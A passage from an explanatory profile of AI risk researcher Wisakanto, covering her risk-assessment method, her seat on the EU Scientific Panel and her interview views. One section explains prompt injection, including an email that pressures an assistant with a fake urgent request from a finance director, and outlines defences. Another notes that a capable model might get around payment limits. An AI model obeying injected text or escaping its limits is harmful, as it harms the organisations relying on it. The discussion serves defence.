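Specialists in risk assessment and high-risk industries reviewed drafts of the method. According to the paper, they liked how it splits up scenarios, traces causes in both directions and records uncertainty. They also wanted exercises to calibrate assessors before they start, and more guidance on particular aspects. Their feedback was on the design and did not test whether the scores are accurate or consistent.

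No one appears to have published a trial of the workbook, and no outside organisation seems to have reported using it. The PRA for AI website lists alpha versions from October and November 2024, an update expected in June 2025, and a detailed case study still to come. Until someone publishes an assessment of a real system, it is impossible to say whether two teams would give the same model similar scores.

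*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a different safety-engineering technique to AI, cites the paper. Jackson and colleagues call the method "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of those colleagues, so the praise is not independent. The two leading proposals they compare are both by other teams. One, from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), starts from historical data on a few chosen scenarios, estimates how much AI adds to each step, and runs simulations to produce a range for the expected yearly damage. It examines fewer threats in more depth, whereas Wisakanto and her colleagues chose breadth. Its acknowledgements thank her and Mallah for advice or review.

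## What other posts does she hold now, and what does she argue in public?

As of December 2026, Wisakanto holds three posts besides her job at CARMA. She is a Research Affiliate at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a member of the EU's Scientific Panel on AI, and chair of the Finnish Center for Safe AI, a network. The EU post is the best documented of the three.

### Oxford and the Finnish Center for Safe AI

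The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative studies how companies, governments and international bodies could govern AI. According to its *Frontier AI Governance* page, its work on the most advanced systems includes an online version of *Open Problems*, the survey Wisakanto co-wrote, and it plans to keep that version updated. The initiative says she studies AI together with the people and institutions around it. Her topics include loss of control and the effects of AI on human autonomy and on "epistemic infrastructure", roughly the means by which a society finds out what is true.

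The initiative doesn't say when she became an affiliate. *Open Problems* (Ziosi et al., February 2026) lists CARMA as her only affiliation, so she probably joined the initiative later, though she may have given only her main employer.

Wisakanto helped to found the Finnish Center for Safe AI and now chairs it, according to an interview with her by Valtiokonttori, Finland's State Treasury. The network's purpose is to encourage AI safety research. The interview appears to be the only public source on the network, and it doesn't include a founding date, a list of members or examples of the network's work.

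### The EU's Scientific Panel

The panel gives the EU's AI Office technical help enforcing the AI Act against companies that usually know much more about their models than regulators do. Its members advise on which general-purpose models pose systemic risk and how to evaluate them. They also support the national authorities that supervise AI products on the market.

Applications were open from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission's call, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), asked for a PhD or equivalent experience. None of Wisakanto's biographies mentions a doctorate, so she presumably qualified through experience. The Commission announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year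 terms.

Wisakanto specialises in risk assessment methods, one of the areas of expertise the European Commission lists for the panel. No country could have more than three members, and Finland has two, Wisakanto and Merja Mattila. Other members include Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, and José Hernández-Orallo, who also tested GPT-4. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge as chair. According to the University of Cambridge, he, Wisakanto and three others on the panel are current or former members of its Leverhulme Centre.

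The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires members to serve in a personal capacity, so Wisakanto doesn't represent CARMA, Oxford or Finland. It also bars members, during their term, from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Wisakanto did her GPT-4 testing years before her term began, so this rule doesn't exclude her. Members must also declare any interest that someone could reasonably think compromises them, including relevant circumstances of close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

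Wisakanto has a possible conflict of interest unrelated to AI companies, because she is the lead author of a risk assessment method and the panel advises on ways of evaluating models. The Commission can take conflicts into account when it assigns tasks. But if it excluded everyone with their own method from such questions, it would lose much of the expertise it recruited.

The panel needs a majority, or 31 of its 60 members, to send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a formal warning about a model. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to take measures, such as demanding documents from the company, or to close the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more information before then.

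The panel member leading a task, called the rapporteur, can also request a company's unpublished documents with the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the other members working on the task may see the documents. This could be useful to Wisakanto because her method needs access that outsiders rarely get, but she would have to keep confidential information to herself.

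How much work she does for the panel is unclear. A task may have one rapporteur and two contributors, which leaves most members without a role in it. The Commission covers travel costs, but it pays members for their work only when they have one of these roles in a task the AI Office requested.

On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents involving AI models. The agenda also included recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, and how well people can still monitor what models are doing. These subjects are close to Wisakanto's research, but the European Commission doesn't name the attendees, so it isn't clear whether she took part.

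### Why she thinks AI is not just another IT system

Wisakanto gave her fullest public account of her views in an interview with Valtiokonttori, Finland's State Treasury. The interview is undated, but its introduction doesn't mention the EU panel, so she probably gave it before June 2026. The article also quotes Virpi Hotti, a data and AI specialist at the State Treasury.

Wisakanto argues that earlier technologies automated tasks, whereas generative AI automates thinking and decision-making. Experts spend much of their time interpreting information and weighing alternatives, and AI can now do some of this. She thinks it is a serious mistake for an organisation to plan for AI as it would for any other IT system.

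The contrast with earlier technology is a little overstated. Banks used software to help decide who got a loan long before generative AI, and Wisakanto's earlier statement for the Future of Life Institute was about automated decision-making in general. The bigger change is in the range of decisions. A credit-scoring program does one job, but a language model can draft a lending policy, apply it to an applicant and write the refusal letter.

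Hotti is more cautious about how much has changed so far. She finds AI very useful for preparatory work, such as going through a lot of material, but says there is little measured evidence of benefits at the national level. Some estimates put efficiency gains at 70 to 90 per cent, while she cites a Bank of Finland estimate of around 1 per cent of GDP. Her view is compatible with Wisakanto's, because people could hand over a lot of their thinking to AI without the economy growing much.

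### Can a language model separate instructions from data?

Wisakanto's technical argument is about security. In ordinary software, programmers can keep commands separate from data. For example, a database can treat whatever a customer types in the name field as a name, even if it looks like a command. A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and any documents as one stream of text, and interprets all of it the same way. A sentence in an incoming email can therefore change what the model does. Wisakanto calls this "a fundamental property of the technology" rather than a bug.

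She adds that natural language is always ambiguous and that attacks increasingly resemble the manipulation of people. Attackers appeal to authority, create urgency and use persuasive language. An attacker might email an AI assistant to say that the finance director needs a file before noon. This is one reason she considers AI partly a psychological and organisational problem.

Security research broadly supports her view. Researchers have repeatedly carried out attacks like the one in the software supplier example, known as prompt injection. To defend against them, developers label sources of text and train models to put the developer's rules ahead of anything in a document. This makes attacks fail more often, but attackers who study a defence have often found wording that gets past it.

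But her claim goes too far if it means that no system can keep instructions and data apart, because engineers can add the separation outside the model. In one design, a model with no access to tools reads the untrusted documents and can pass on only answers in a fixed form, such as a date or an amount. A second model, which never sees the documents, decides what to do. A hidden instruction could still make the first model report the wrong amount, but it couldn't make the system email a file to a stranger. The drawback is that people often want an assistant to read a message and do what it asks. Researchers are also experimenting with models that process instructions and data differently, so the weakness may not be permanent.

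### Treating AI as an insider

Since organisations can't rule out such failures, Wisakanto argues that they should design systems to keep the damage small. Her advice is to "treat your AI as an insider, and plan for a bounded failure". In security, an insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee, who could cause harm by mistake, out of malice or because an outsider tricked them. Companies can't guarantee that no employee will ever do this, so they restrict what each person can open and require a second signature for large payments. Treating an AI system as an insider would mean limiting its access in the same way.

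Suppose a firm lets an AI agent pay invoices totalling up to €2,000 a day, and an accountant checks the payments every five days. If the limit holds, the firm can lose at most €10,000 between checks. The firm can work out this maximum without knowing how the agent might go wrong, which is an advantage over risk assessment.

However, the limit protects only that firm. If 10,000 firms use the same agent with the same limit and one trick works on every copy, they could lose €100 million together. Ziosi and colleagues treat measures for the whole AI ecosystem separately from safeguards on a single system, and such shared failures are a good reason to have both.

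Prevention is still necessary for the disasters CARMA worries about most, because limiting damage helps least with them. The firm can survive losing €10,000 and then tighten its controls, but a society might not recover from an engineered pandemic. If a model gives someone instructions for making a pathogen, that person still has them after the developer switches the model off. The payment limit also works only if the agent can't change it. A model that is good at finding software flaws might get around its restrictions, so its developer would need strong evidence that it couldn't or wouldn't.

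Wisakanto's advice allows for this, since she tells organisations to ask what the worst outcome would be and "whether that is acceptable", which implies that they shouldn't use a system if it isn't. But many organisations would struggle to identify the worst outcome. Ziosi and colleagues say that most don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. What counts as acceptable is also unsettled. A firm can decide how much of its own money to risk, but it has no obvious right to decide how much harm the public should risk.

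### Power and people's sense of agency

Wisakanto also sees AI as a form of power, because it affects who controls information and who sets the rules for how systems work. She thinks Finns talk too much about productivity and too little about what people lose as AI advances. She gives no example in the interview, but Hotti's concern about digital sovereignty is one. Many widely used AI systems run on global platforms whose development a single organisation, or even a state, can't direct. If a Finnish agency depends on one and the owner changes the terms, the agency may have little choice but to accept.

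According to Valtiokonttori, Wisakanto thinks public debate swings between treating AI as an almost limitless source of efficiency and as a threat to all humanity, while the greatest risks and opportunities lie in everyday work and decision-making. This emphasis is surprising because her severity scale goes up to 500 million deaths. The wording is the journalist's, so she may have put it less strongly. The two views are also compatible if large harms can grow out of ordinary ones, and her method involves looking for ways small harms spread and add up.

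Her worry about people's sense of agency follows from her research at Cambridge. She fears that if AI starts to guide people's work without their noticing, they will see themselves as users of systems and no longer as the ones in charge. She wants organisations to keep defining where a human decides, where a machine decides, and why.

Defining this on paper may not be enough. A caseworker who approves 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day formally makes every decision, but has less than two and a half minutes for each. Hotti points to a slower problem. Experts develop their understanding by working through research and reports, and if they leave that to AI, they may never become good enough to notice its mistakes. Neither she nor Wisakanto cites measurements, but an organisation could collect some by adding deliberate errors to the recommendations and counting how many its staff catch.

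Wisakanto also advises organisations to build the capacity to adapt quickly instead of trying to predict where AI is going. Her own methods for estimating probabilities involve some forecasting, but assessing what one system could do over the next year requires much less of it than predicting the future of the technology. The difference is smaller over five years, which her workbook also allows, because assessors have to guess how the system and its surroundings will change.

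She thinks Finland could set an example for other countries because it is highly digitalised and its people trust one another. But she believes this chance won't last, since new uses of AI can become routine before anyone has properly assessed them. Trust could make that problem worse if it leads people to adopt AI systems quickly and question them less.
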